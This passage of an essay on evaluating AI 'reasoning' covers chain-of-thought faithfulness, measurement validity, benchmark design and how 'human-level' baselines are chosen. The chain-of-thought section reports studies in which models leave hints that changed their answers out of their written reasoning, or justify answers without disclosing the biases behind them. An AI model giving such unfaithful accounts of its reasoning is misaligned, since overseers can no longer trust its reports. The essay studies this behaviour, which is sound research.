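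The student resembles someone in Block's paper who speaks only English but has memorised replies in Chinese. Both give sensible answers that someone else worked out. An examiner could detect the student's memorisation by changing an assumption in the theorem. Memory also helps little with a theorem nobody has proved, so AI proofs of open problems are more relevant to novelty than exam scores are.

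No question or psychologist's test battery would expose Block's machine within the hour, because its programmers have prepared a reply to every possible question. If programmers built many such machines, each imitating a different person, the machines' scores would correlate in the same pattern as human scores. Correlations alone therefore can't show that a system meets the definition based on human ability, which also requires it to solve problems without relying on stored answers.

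One objection to Block is that, by his reasoning, any machine's intelligence would belong to its programmers. He replies that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as children do even though their parents helped to produce it. He also denies that a machine must work as people do to be intelligent. He says it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved as we do but had very different mental mechanisms. His argument rules out certain processes, such as looking up every reply, but doesn't require a human one. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the lookup machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

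Nobody could build the machine. Someone who types 200 characters a minute on a keyboard with 30 characters can produce more than 10^17,000 different strings in an hour. Only a tiny fraction would be sensible conversations, but even those would be far too many to store. Block is attacking a definition, so the machine only has to be possible in principle. If S keeps answering correctly on enough new and varied questions, it can't be relying on a complete table of answers, though it might be using shortcuts that need less storage.

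### Written steps as evidence of process

Researchers call the steps that a language model writes before its answer a chain of thought. The steps seem to show the process directly, but only if the model used them to reach its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes this condition precise. Let *P* be the prompt, *C* the chain of thought and *A* the answer. In faithful reasoning, the prompt influences the answer through the written steps:

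*P* → *C* → *A*

In unfaithful reasoning, the prompt can also influence the answer directly (*P* → *A*), so the steps may look plausible without being the computation that produced the answer.

Researchers often use hints to test whether a model's chain of thought includes what influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a remark such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B and its chain of thought doesn't mention the professor, it has left out something that changed the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models mentioned their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time. The rate depends on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

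These results show that written reasoning is often incomplete, but not that the written steps had no effect. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found problems even without planted hints. On naturally worded questions, models justified answers without disclosing the systematic biases behind them, and used clearly illogical shortcuts to simplify problems. Models trained to produce long chains of thought did better but still had both faults.

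A more direct test is to change a step and see whether the answer changes. Most researchers have done this by editing the text. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, instead altered the model's internal activity, choosing changes that should produce a particular new answer if the model was using the step. Text editing gave a faithfulness rate of 88.2%, 11.4 percentage points higher than the internal test on the same items. On the easiest items, the gap reached 20 points.

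Such findings suggest that a model may not need its written steps when a problem is easy. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, as well as evidence of "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. But reasoning is not always more faithful on harder problems. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found that the faithfulness rate of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, fell from 68% on two-step problems to 30% on six-step problems. The rate for the somewhat larger Qwen3-4B stayed fairly flat.

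Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked for internal concepts that a model used both when it answered directly and when it wrote out its reasoning. They removed those concepts and measured how much the probability of the answer fell. The effect varied substantially between the model's layers. They concluded that researchers need causal tests to establish that written reasoning is faithful, because its resemblance to the model's internal concepts is not enough.

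This is why the table lists the model with faulty steps as "unclear". It may have reached the answer by a sound route that its text doesn't accurately describe, by a shortcut, or by luck. An evaluator who marks it down for the faulty text may overlook an ability it has. Similarly, an evaluator who credits S with reasoning because its steps read well may be crediting an ability that S didn't use to reach its answers. S's puzzles are short, and if they are easy for S, its written steps may be especially poor evidence of how it solved them.

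### Contested and mislabelled concepts

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the term "essentially contested concepts" for ideas such as art and democracy, whose proper use people keep disputing with good arguments on each side. Such concepts imply approval, have several parts that people can rank differently, and stay open to revision as circumstances change. "Reasoning" fits much of this description because the word implies approval, people disagree about whether sound steps matter more than success on new problems, and machines keep producing cases that earlier users of the word never had to consider.

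Critics of AI have often revised their standards after a machine met them. Chollet quotes the writer Pamela McCorduck's complaint that whenever a computer learned to do something, such as play good checkers, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. He thinks the critics had a point. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used general intelligence to learn it, but a machine's builders can supply the skill directly. A new standard is more convincing if the critic can say in advance what a machine would have to do to meet it.

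Some disputes about reasoning are merely verbal. Two people may agree about everything S does, yet one says that it reasons, meaning that it solves the puzzles, and the other says that it doesn't, meaning that it takes shortcuts. Separating the two definitions ends that argument, but neither this nor any experiment can settle which definition of "reasoning" to use.

Psychologists use the term "jingle fallacy" for the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes planning and theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want, in "on-the-spot reasoning". Burnell and colleagues put both outside reasoning but include arithmetic, which Hendrycks and colleagues class as mathematical ability. A system that was good at arithmetic and bad at planning could therefore get a high "reasoning" score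 under Burnell and colleagues' scheme and a low one under Hendrycks and colleagues'.

The jangle fallacy is assuming that two things differ because they have different names. Burnell and colleagues list "fluid reasoning" under problem solving and define it as finding patterns and applying them to novel problems. Hendrycks and colleagues base "on-the-spot reasoning" on much the same ability, which they take from CHC theory. Someone who read that S was strong in both might count one achievement twice.

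### Whether evaluators should drop the word

Testers could avoid these confusions by replacing "reasoning" in their results with a description of the task, such as "deduction from up to five stated premises, in English, without tools". A buyer would then know what S did, and another laboratory could check it. The description also avoids the human associations of "reasoning".

But narrower words can be ambiguous in the same way. "Deduction" may mean giving the answers that follow from the premises or working them out from the premises, and Block's machine does only the first. A list of narrow scores also doesn't show whether the abilities are related, which many people want to know. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness, which is a useful concept even though no single factor defines fitness. Running, swimming and sit-ups are different activities, but people who do well at one tend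 to do well at the others. If Freiesleben's proposed tests showed a similar pattern in models' scores on reasoning tasks, a broad term would describe something that the separate scores do not.

An evaluator who calls a person's success on a puzzle "reasoning" and a machine's identical success "puzzle-solving" has assumed that the two differ, which may be unfair. The distinction may be justified, since people and machines can reach the same answer in different ways, but the evaluator needs evidence for it.

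Evaluators have the strongest reason to avoid the word "reasoning" when they have run only a single benchmark, which rarely supports more than the definition by result. Using the word is reasonable when they state which definition they mean and have tested for it. S's makers could report its puzzle score, and claim that it reasons under the novelty definition only after testing it on types of problem that are new to it.

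## Turning a definition into a test

Once S's makers have chosen a definition of reasoning, they still have to turn it into items, an answer key and a score. Political scientists do similar work with words such as "democracy". Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, divided the work into four levels, which Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, adapted to AI:

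1. The background concept is everything people mean by a word, including meanings that conflict.
2. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, which states what observable behaviour counts as evidence and how the pieces of evidence combine.
3. The instruments are the practical means of measuring, such as items, instructions to graders and scoring rules.
4. The measurements are the resulting scores.

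Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every idea of what demeaning means. To systematise it, researchers might choose three groups and a list of language patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or a disease, and define the amount of demeaning text as the number of times these patterns occur. To build an instrument, they decide who will do the counting and write guidelines for them. Before producing scores, they also have to decide which of the system's outputs to describe and how to sample them.

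Keeping the definition separate from the instrument lets more people criticise the definition. Someone with a disability might notice that its list omits the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational", but would struggle to find the same gap in a scoring program.

Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers often go from the background concept to the instrument without writing a full definition. The paper introducing MATH, a mathematics benchmark, describes the benchmark's subject in terms of problem-solving abilities, while the FrontierMath paper refers to AI's potential contributions to mathematical research.

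### Errors that look like other errors

S loses a mark whenever its answer differs from the key, whatever the cause, so an error at any level can look like a failure of S. Suppose an item reads: "Either Ana or Ben was at the meeting. Ana was there. Was Ben there?" S answers "no", but the key has "can't tell". Logicians usually allow both parts of "either A or B" to be true, while in everyday English the phrase often rules out both being true. If the makers' definition specified the logicians' sense, and the instructions explained it, S has made a mistake. If the definition specified the everyday sense, the key is wrong. If the definition left the sense open, the makers have no basis for marking either answer wrong.

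An instrument can also work well and measure the wrong thing. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses software that selects American patients for extra help with complex health problems. The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest need for care, but many of these programs predicted the cost of care instead. Cost depends on access to care as well as need, and Black and white patients with similar needs had very different past costs. Only 18% of the patients one program selected were Black. Comparing its predictions with later costs would not have exposed the problem, because a program can predict costs accurately and still select the wrong patients.

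Critics may confuse the levels too. Adcock and Collier imagine a researcher who questions whether Mexico deserved 5 out of 10 for democracy before the ruling party handed over power in 2000. The researcher may think the score doesn't fit the scale's definition of democracy, or may want a different definition. Similarly, someone who says S's puzzles "aren't real reasoning" may be criticising the puzzles or the definition, and better puzzles would answer only the first criticism.

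Wallach and colleagues suggest locating an error by comparing the scores with those from another instrument that uses the same definition. If the two disagree, at least one is probably flawed. If the second instrument uses a different definition, the disagreement could come from the definitions, the instruments or both. When two reasoning benchmarks rank the same models differently, a reader should compare their definitions before deciding that one is bad.

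### Content validity and its two threats

Content validity is the degree to which a test covers the whole of a construct and nothing else. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into three parts:

- Contestedness concerns whether people disagree about the construct's meaning. If they do, testers should at least state which meaning they are using.
- Substantive validity requires the test to include everything relevant to the construct and only that. A measure of social and economic status based on income alone fails this requirement, because it would rate a wealthy artist with a low income too low.
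- Structural validity requires the rule for combining the parts into a score to match how the parts are related.

Construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance are both failures of substantive validity. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, describes them as a test being too narrow and too broad, and thinks that every test is to some extent both. He also divides irrelevant variance into irrelevant difficulty, which makes scores too low, and irrelevant easiness, which makes them too high. One reasoning item can illustrate all of these faults:

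> Every cetacean is a mammal. Every mammal is a vertebrate. Moby is a whale. Is Moby a vertebrate?

The keyed answer is "yes". Someone who doesn't know that whales are cetaceans can't connect the third sentence to the first, so the item is harder for a reason unrelated to deduction. The item is also too easy, because anyone who knows that whales have backbones can say "yes" without using the first two sentences. A very careful reader might reply that the premises don't settle the question, since none of them states that whales are cetaceans, and would lose the mark for reasoning more strictly than the item's writer.

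Underrepresentation is a fault of the whole test. If all 500 items involved applying general rules to a single case and had the answer "yes", a program that always printed "yes" would get full marks, and the test would not show whether S can recognise that a conclusion doesn't follow.

Whether a skill or fact is irrelevant to a test depends on the construct the test is meant to measure. Messick points out that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of what an American council of mathematics teachers calls "mathematical power". Likewise, knowing that whales are cetaceans is irrelevant to deduction but could fairly be tested in biology.

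### Evidence-centred design

Educational testers use evidence-centred design to avoid such faults. *Evidence-Centered Assessment Design* (Mislevy and Riconscente, 2005) takes the order of the method's steps from Messick. The tester first states the claim the test should support, then the behaviour that would be evidence for it, and then the task that would bring out that behaviour.

They compare a test to a court case. The claim is that the defendant stole a red car, and the evidence is that a witness saw the defendant driving a red car soon after the theft. They call the general assumption that connects the two a warrant, which here is roughly that a thief is likely to drive the stolen car away. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a friend might have lent the defendant a different red car. Test designers also need to consider other explanations for a right or wrong answer, and build in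 ways to check them.

*ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to AI benchmarks. It covers five decisions: which capabilities to measure, what items to put in the pool, under what conditions systems will answer them, which items from the pool to use, and how to turn responses into scores. For each decision, the benchmark's makers describe their choice, justify it and supply evidence that it works. Liu and colleagues examined BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM and found that many of their design choices lacked justification, validation or proper documentation.

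### A blueprint for deductive reasoning

Suppose S's makers use this method to build a new test of deductive reasoning in text. They begin with the three main decisions:

- Claim: S can tell what follows from a short set of statements in plain English.
- Behaviour: given some premises and a conclusion, S correctly says whether the conclusion must be true, must be false or remains open.
- Task: S reads a few sentences about invented people and places, followed by a conclusion, and answers "true", "false" or "open".

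The people and places are invented so that S can't answer from general knowledge. The definition leaves out several things many people would call reasoning, such as weighing uncertain evidence, questioning a premise or working out a conclusion that nobody has supplied.

The makers then draw up a blueprint, a plan of how many items of each type the test will contain. Its rows are types of inference, and its last three columns are levels of difficulty, which the makers define by the number of premises S has to combine.

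| Inference type | Example, with its answer | 2 premises | 4 premises | 6 premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If–then | If the bakery is open, the lamp is lit. The lamp is not lit. Conclusion: the bakery is open. (False) | 30 items | 30 items | 30 items |
| Either–or | Ana or Ben, or both, took the bus. Ana did not take the bus. Conclusion: Ben took the bus. (True) | 30 items | 30 items | 30 items |
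| All, some, none | All the clerks are runners. Some runners are painters. Conclusion: some clerks are painters. (Open) | 30 items | 30 items | 30 items |
| Order | Cem arrived before Dee. Dee arrived before Eva. Conclusion: Cem arrived before Eva. (True) | 30 items | 30 items | 30 items |

The test has 360 items, 30 in each of 12 cells. Each cell has ten items for each of the three answers, so S would get about a third right by guessing. The makers write an "open" item by taking one with a definite answer and changing a premise so that the conclusion is possible but not certain. A program generates a large pool of items from sentence patterns and word lists, then draws the 30 for each cell at random. A second program checks the logic, and two readers check that the English matches it. Using new items makes contamination less likely.

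The makers add two sets of control items to check other explanations for a low score. Forty vocabulary items test whether S understands the words that the main items depend on, such as "neither" and "at least one". Forty format items state the answer outright, and S only has to give it in the required form. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such skills separately, and using retries, to distinguish trouble with the format from failure at the task. To check for irrelevant easiness, the makers also run the main items with the premises removed. If S then scores well above a third, the conclusions contain clues to the answers.

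The makers fix the scoring rule before S takes the test:

- A right answer earns one mark, and a wrong or missing answer earns none.
- If S replies in the wrong format, it gets one reminder and may restate its answer.
- A good score is at least 90% overall and at least 80% in every cell.
- S must also get at least 38 of the 40 items right in each control set. If it doesn't, the makers revise the wording or format and test it again before drawing any conclusion about deduction.

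Each cell has a minimum score to support structural validity. Without it, S could answer every item in 11 cells correctly, fail every item in the twelfth and still score 330 out of 360, or about 92%. The thresholds are a matter of judgment, and a hospital might reasonably demand higher ones than a games company.

Suppose S gets 338 of the 360 items right and meets all the other conditions. Its makers could then publish this sentence, with an error bar:

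> S correctly classifies about 94% of conclusions as true, false or open, in one attempt and without tools, on problems with two, four or six premises in plain English and four common types of inference.

This would show that S "reasons" only by the definition based on results. It would not show that S reasons "at human level", since no people took the test. A bad score would support an equally narrow claim. If S passed the control items but got only 60% of the main items right, that would show that S was unreliable at this task under these conditions, not that it can't reason.

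The blueprint might still be wrong. If most models found six-premise items no harder than two-premise ones, the number of premises would be a poor measure of difficulty. A lawyer might object that the grid has no rules with exceptions, which are common in legal reasoning. The makers could add a row for them or state the omission. Either would be easier before they had written any items.

### What published benchmarks do

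Bean and colleagues examined how the makers of published benchmarks handle these decisions. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a language model, then screened the titles and abstracts, which left 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers chose 445. Reasoning was the most common subject, at 18.5%. The review does not cover benchmarks that companies released without publishing at one of these conferences.

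One reviewer coded most of the papers, but two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46. They gave the same answers 68.1% of the time on average, across 30 questions. Bean and colleagues also report a kappa statistic, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*P* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

Here *P* is the proportion of cases in which the reviewers agreed and *k* is the number of possible answers. Random answers would produce a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement would produce 1. The average kappa was 0.524, which Bean and colleagues call moderate, but kappa was much lower for some of the questions behind their main findings.

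| Finding | Share of papers | Reviewers agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% | 53.7% | 0.07 |
| The definition is contested | 47.8% of those with a definition | 48.8% | 0.32 |
| The paper offers evidence of validity | 53.4% | 53.7% | 0.31 |
| The paper compares models with people | 32.4% | 80.5% | 0.61 |
| The paper uses statistical tests or estimates uncertainty | 16.0% | Not reported | Not reported |

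Two reviewers agreed only slightly more than half the time on whether a paper defined what it measured. The review therefore has a mild form of the problem it describes, because "defined" can mean anything from a passing phrase to a full specification. The share of contested definitions is also uncertain. The appendix counts 225 contested and 203 widely agreed definitions, which would make the contested ones a small majority, but the evidence supports only "about half". The finding that few papers use statistics is probably more reliable, because checking whether a paper reports a statistical test takes less interpretation.

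Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define what they are measuring, avoid measuring anything else, choose representative items and acknowledge the limits of reused data. They should also prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse the errors that models make and explain why the benchmark is valid. The review applies this advice to GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Its makers wanted to test reasoning rather than arithmetic, so they gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would change the benchmark itself, letting models answer with a mathematical expression for the scoring program to work out, so that a model without a calculator would not be at a disadvantage.

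In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) cite the review to support their claim that many benchmarks are "largely useless" because they lack validity or evidence of it. That claim is harsher than the review's own conclusion. A benchmark can be valid even if its makers never argued that it was. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K "generally valid" for school mathematics, though they want more clarity when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning. For most benchmarks without published evidence of validity, the fair conclusion is that nobody has shown what they measure.

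### Whether a finite test can show a general ability

A benchmark could follow all eight recommendations and still cover only a limited set of tasks. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no fixed dataset can measure a general ability such as language understanding. Their title comes from a children's book in which *Sesame Street*'s Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. Raji and colleagues think that a benchmark, like the museum, can hold only a finite and particular selection, and that adding more tasks would not solve this.

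They also object to how researchers select tasks. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of language tasks, began with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues. Its makers then removed tasks with licensing problems, complex formats, or too little room for models to improve. The remaining tasks did not systematically cover the skills that understanding requires, such as handling negation. Even so, when a Microsoft model beat the human score on GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, in 2021, the company called the result "an important milestone toward general AI".

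One reply is that all testing relies on samples. A tester can estimate how many of a dictionary's 50,000 words a person knows by asking about 100 of them chosen at random. Similarly, 360 random items are enough to estimate S's accuracy on the blueprint's entire pool, however large the pool is. If a test were disqualified for being finite, no exam could show anything beyond a candidate's answers to its questions.

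This is a good reply to the complaint about size, but only when there is something to sample from. A vocabulary tester can sample from a dictionary, but nobody has a list of all reasoning tasks, or agrees on how much of that list should be law, chess or household planning, so nobody can draw a random sample of reasoning in general. Adding 100 types of task to a benchmark would make it broader without solving this problem. Raji and colleagues accept benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks and recommend developing test items systematically, so the blueprint is more an example of their advice than an exception to it.

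Psychologists have no list of all reasoning tasks either, but they can generalise from short tests because they know which abilities are correlated in people. To generalise from a benchmark, researchers would need similar evidence from AI systems, using tasks outside the benchmark. Raji and colleagues' argument is compatible with this. They would expect the makers of a legitimate test of general ability to choose its tasks systematically or by reference to a theory of that ability, and GLUE's makers did neither.

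A test's makers can define its domain well and still choose that domain for convenience. S's makers may have chosen their four types of inference partly because a program can generate and check them, much as GLUE's makers dropped tasks with awkward formats. But the sentence about S's 94% specifies which types of inference the test covered, whereas the phrase "general language understanding" doesn't indicate what GLUE left out.

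## Which humans "human-level" refers to

S's makers can now describe what a test covers, but the newspaper's headline also compares S with people. "Human-level" is an incomplete description until someone specifies which people took the test, which statistic summarises their scores, and the conditions they worked under. The statistic might be the mean, the median (the middle score in the group) or the best score. The conditions include time, tools, pay and practice.

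Suppose the company collects more human scores on S's 500 puzzles. This table shows invented results, and each row after the first changes only one of the three blanks.

| People | Statistic | Conditions | Human score | S, at 92%, is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online volunteers | Mean | 30 seconds per puzzle, flat fee | 84% | Above human level |
| Online volunteers | Mean | No time limit, bonus for each right answer | 92% | At human level |
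| Logic lecturers | Mean | 30 seconds per puzzle, flat fee | 95% | Below human level |
| Online volunteers | Best score | 30 seconds per puzzle, flat fee | 98% | Below human level |

S and the puzzles are the same in every row, and every row is accurate. A company looking for investors would probably quote the first row, while a critic would probably quote the last.

### Human scores on the ARC puzzles

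Real benchmarks offer the same choice. ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to Chollet's visual puzzles, has at least four human scores, which *ARC AGI 2 Human Baseline Surpassed (Updated)*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, tries to reconcile:

- The official leaderboard lists a "Human Panel" at 100%. This means that at least two people solved each puzzle, or part of it, out of the nine or ten who typically tried.
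- The technical report gives an average of 75%, which the post suspects is high because it includes many easier practice puzzles.
- The benchmark's website gives an average of 60%, but it is unclear for which puzzles.
- On the 120 puzzles that determine an AI system's place on the leaderboard, about 4.8 people solved each one, so the post puts the average at 53% or lower.

A model that scored 60% would be above, at or below human level depending on which of these figures a reader chose. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 85%, which beats all three averages but not the panel. The post's author knows of no individual who has scored 100%. The panel combines the successes of different people, so a system could outperform every participant and still fall below human level by that measure.

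Pay may have affected these scores too. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, on top of a fee for attending. As the post points out, the best way to earn more was to give up quickly on hard puzzles. The 53% may therefore understate what the same people could do if they had a reason to persist.

The next version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on 458 members of the public in San Francisco, who had one attempt at each game. The foundation calls the benchmark "100% solvable by humans", meaning that each game was beaten by at least two people. That doesn't indicate how a typical player did, but the foundation's results for 25 public games do. Players won 145 of 342 attempts at those games, or 42%.

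The foundation also used to judge a system's efficiency on each level against the second-best human player, but switched to the median player after finding that one lucky run could set the standard. AutumnBench uses a standard between these two, the 80th percentile of 20 human attempts at each problem, according to PPC Land's *MIT researchers expose major gaps in AI world understanding*. Few people could match that on every problem, because they would have to be in the top fifth each time.

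### Test conditions and missing details

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, measured how much testing conditions affect people's answers to questions about images. They took 960 questions from ten benchmarks and reduced each to two possible answers. Participants saw the image for either 80 milliseconds or as long as they liked, and read the question either only after the image or both before and after it. Accuracy rose from 66.9% when participants had 80 milliseconds and read the question only afterwards to 81.0% when they had unlimited time and also read the question first.

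Of the 20 models Kang and colleagues tested, 13 beat people in the hardest condition but only six did in the easiest. Seven models were therefore above or below human level depending on the condition in which people were tested, which most benchmark reports omit. Kang and colleagues recommend the easiest condition as the standard because it best matches how testers give a model the question and the image. Even scores from that condition don't show the limit of human ability, since participants couldn't zoom in. On V\*, a benchmark that often depends on small details in large images, participants scored 60.6% in the easiest condition, while the published human score is 98.95%. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the published one covers the whole benchmark in its original format.

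Kang and colleagues also examined the reports that introduced 101 benchmarks of this kind. Only 49 included a human baseline, and 28 of those didn't state how many people took part. One report mentioned a time limit and one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the original studies may have been careful, but readers can't tell from the reports whether they were.

The problem extends beyond images. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review of human baselines in AI testing by Wei, Paskov and colleagues. The review found small samples, samples of whoever was easy to recruit, people and models tested on different items, and no estimates of uncertainty. Any of these flaws could make a model look better or worse relative to humans than it is.

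*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, covers most of what a reader would need to know about a human baseline. Under the standard, a developer should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how it recruited them and what resources they could use. It should also report any differences between the human and AI tests, and explain the choice of statistic if it isn't the mean or the one used for the model. A developer without a human baseline should explain why it has none.

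A human score also depends on the answer key. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks, mostly on subjective matters such as humour and morality. On average, people agreed with the key 69.7% of the time. On a test of recognising supportive remarks, they agreed 45% of the time, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. A model that matched the key 90% of the time on such a test would score far above human level, but perhaps only because it shared the opinions of whoever wrote the key.

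### How much nine people can show

Nine people averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 everyday reasoning and trick questions. The AI research group Epoch AI notes on its *SimpleBench* page that they answered only some of the questions, and it calls this human baseline provisional.

The uncertainty in the average depends on how much the nine scores varied. Assume a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so that typical scores ran from the mid-seventies to the mid-nineties. The standard error of the mean is then 10/√9, or about 3.3 points. With so few people, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.31 standard errors on each side instead of the usual 1.96:

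83.7 ± 2.31 × 3.3 ≈ 83.7 ± 7.7

The average for similar people could therefore plausibly lie anywhere from 76% to 91%.

The assumed spread is reasonable if each person answered 25 questions. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) reports that number, but Tabbit, a browser company, could not recheck its source. Even if all nine people had the same ability, chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 7.4 points, and the interval would be ±5.7 points. If differences in ability raised the standard deviation to 15 points, the interval would be ±11.5 points.

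SimpleBench once stated that people outperformed every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but has since crossed the claim out. The claim was never secure, because the 1.8-point gap between Claude Fable and the human average of 83.7% is much smaller than the uncertainty in that average. For the same reason, models that have since passed 83.7% have not necessarily outperformed people. Tabbit lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% in September 2026, which is still inside the interval around the human average. With the same spread of scores, narrowing that interval to ±2 points would take about 100 people.

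A larger sample would not settle which people or which statistic to use. An earlier version of the *Simple Bench* website stated that English speakers, including "smart highschoolers", "can score 90%+". Some people may score that high even if the average is 83.7%, but a 90% threshold sets a higher standard for models.

### Three proposed standards

Researchers have proposed standards that would apply to many tests at once. Three of them fill in the blanks very differently.

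| Proposal | People | Statistic | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Well-educated adults | Score on tasks such people can often do, averaged over ten domains | Anyone may run the tests, using the best available |
| Burnell and colleagues | A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education | Percentile on each of ten faculties | The same instructions, response format and tools for people and AI |
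| Romero and colleagues | The world's population | Share of people who would succeed | An exam like the one that supplied the data |

Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They mean one such adult, not the combined knowledge of all of them. They score models on ten domains derived from CHC theory, each worth up to 10 points. In 2025, GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 received 10 for mathematics, 10 for reading and writing, 7 for on-the-spot reasoning, and 0 for storing long-term memories. These scores do not indicate how current models would perform.

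Critics disagree about how well this definition specifies which humans it means. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises it for defining the reference group precisely and using population norms. Burnell and colleagues count it among existing efforts that lack "robust comparisons to human performance". The definition is clearer than "humans", but Hendrycks and colleagues aim for abilities that well-educated people "frequently" have, without saying how frequent is enough. For example, the mathematics domain includes calculus, on which many well-educated historians would lose marks.

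Burnell and colleagues would instead give the same tasks to the AI system and to a large sample of adults, then report the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. This shows the variation among people that an average hides. They exclude adults without an upper secondary education because they want to predict performance in situations that call for schooling. This exclusion probably raises the standard, so readers who take "human" to mean any adult need to know about it.

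Giving the AI system and the people the same tools can defeat the purpose of a test. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a memory test about historical events, which becomes a test of searching if the system can look the events up. They think testers need to decide which tools to allow for each test. Many of the tests don't exist yet. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes to develop tests for five of the ten faculties, including learning and attention.

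### Levels set by the world's population

Romero and colleagues want a scale on which each level corresponds to a share of humanity. If *p* is the share of the world's population that would answer an item correctly, the item's level is

*L* = −log_*B*(*p*)

where *B* is a base that determines how quickly the levels become rarer. With *B* = 10, an item that 1% of people could answer is at level 2, because −log₁₀(0.01) = 2. An item that 20% could answer is at level 0.7. An older version of the scale adds half a level to each, so a reader has to know which version a score uses.

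Existing scales rate how much of each ability an item from a public test demands. Going up one level on a scale divides the share of people who succeed by a base, *B*. Romero and colleagues found that no single base suits every scale, and they estimate *B* at about 1.7 for quantitative reasoning and 32 for the length of a task. The original assumption that *B* is always 10 would make success at the same level on two scales appear equally rare among people when it isn't.

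Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues ask language models to estimate *p*. For example, they tell the models that 19% of pupils solved a problem about walking speed from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The models then estimate the share of people worldwide who would solve it, taking into account age, schooling, forgetting, health and other factors.

Romero and colleagues checked this method by giving models the results of one subgroup of test-takers and asking them to estimate the result for everyone who took the test. The models helped on ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, where their estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 points for the subgroup's unadjusted result. They added little or nothing on TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, where their estimates were off by 12 to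 16 points and the unadjusted results by 12.9. The unadjusted TIMSS results also correlated more strongly with the true ones (0.83) than any model's estimates did (0.53 to 0.71).

The errors varied by country. The models' estimates had a correlation of about 0.59 with the real results for a group that included the United States, England and Australia, but only about 0.02 for a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Because the method fails for many countries, it is a doubtful way to estimate a figure for the world. Neither check tests the final step, which extends the estimates from people who sat an exam to people who never would, because no data exist to compare with the estimates for the second group.

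The formula magnifies errors on hard items. If a model overestimates the share of people who succeed by three percentage points, the level falls only from 0.30 to 0.28 when the true share is 50%, but from 2 to 1.4 when it is 1%. Accurate estimates therefore matter most at the high levels, where few people succeed and human data are scarcest.

Kang and colleagues asked 12 models to predict how a person would answer under conditions such as an 80-millisecond glimpse. The instructions changed many of the models' answers but didn't bring them closer to people's answers. Predicting individual answers differs from estimating a population's success rate, but the result suggests that models can't yet replace human participants.

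Even with perfect estimates, some readers would object to the reference group. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the world's population includes babies and people with cognitive decline, which may make "human level" easier to reach than if the reference group were educated, healthy adults. They reply that the population only fixes the units, much as an agreed length fixes the metre, and that anyone can then place a narrower group on the same scale. This is a good answer if people report results as levels, but it doesn't help a reader who sees only "above human level".

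### Averages and uneven profiles

A standard that covers several abilities must also specify whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues add up scores across domains, so a high score in one can offset a low one elsewhere. But a total of 100 requires full marks in every domain, so *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* interprets their definition as requiring parity across the whole profile.

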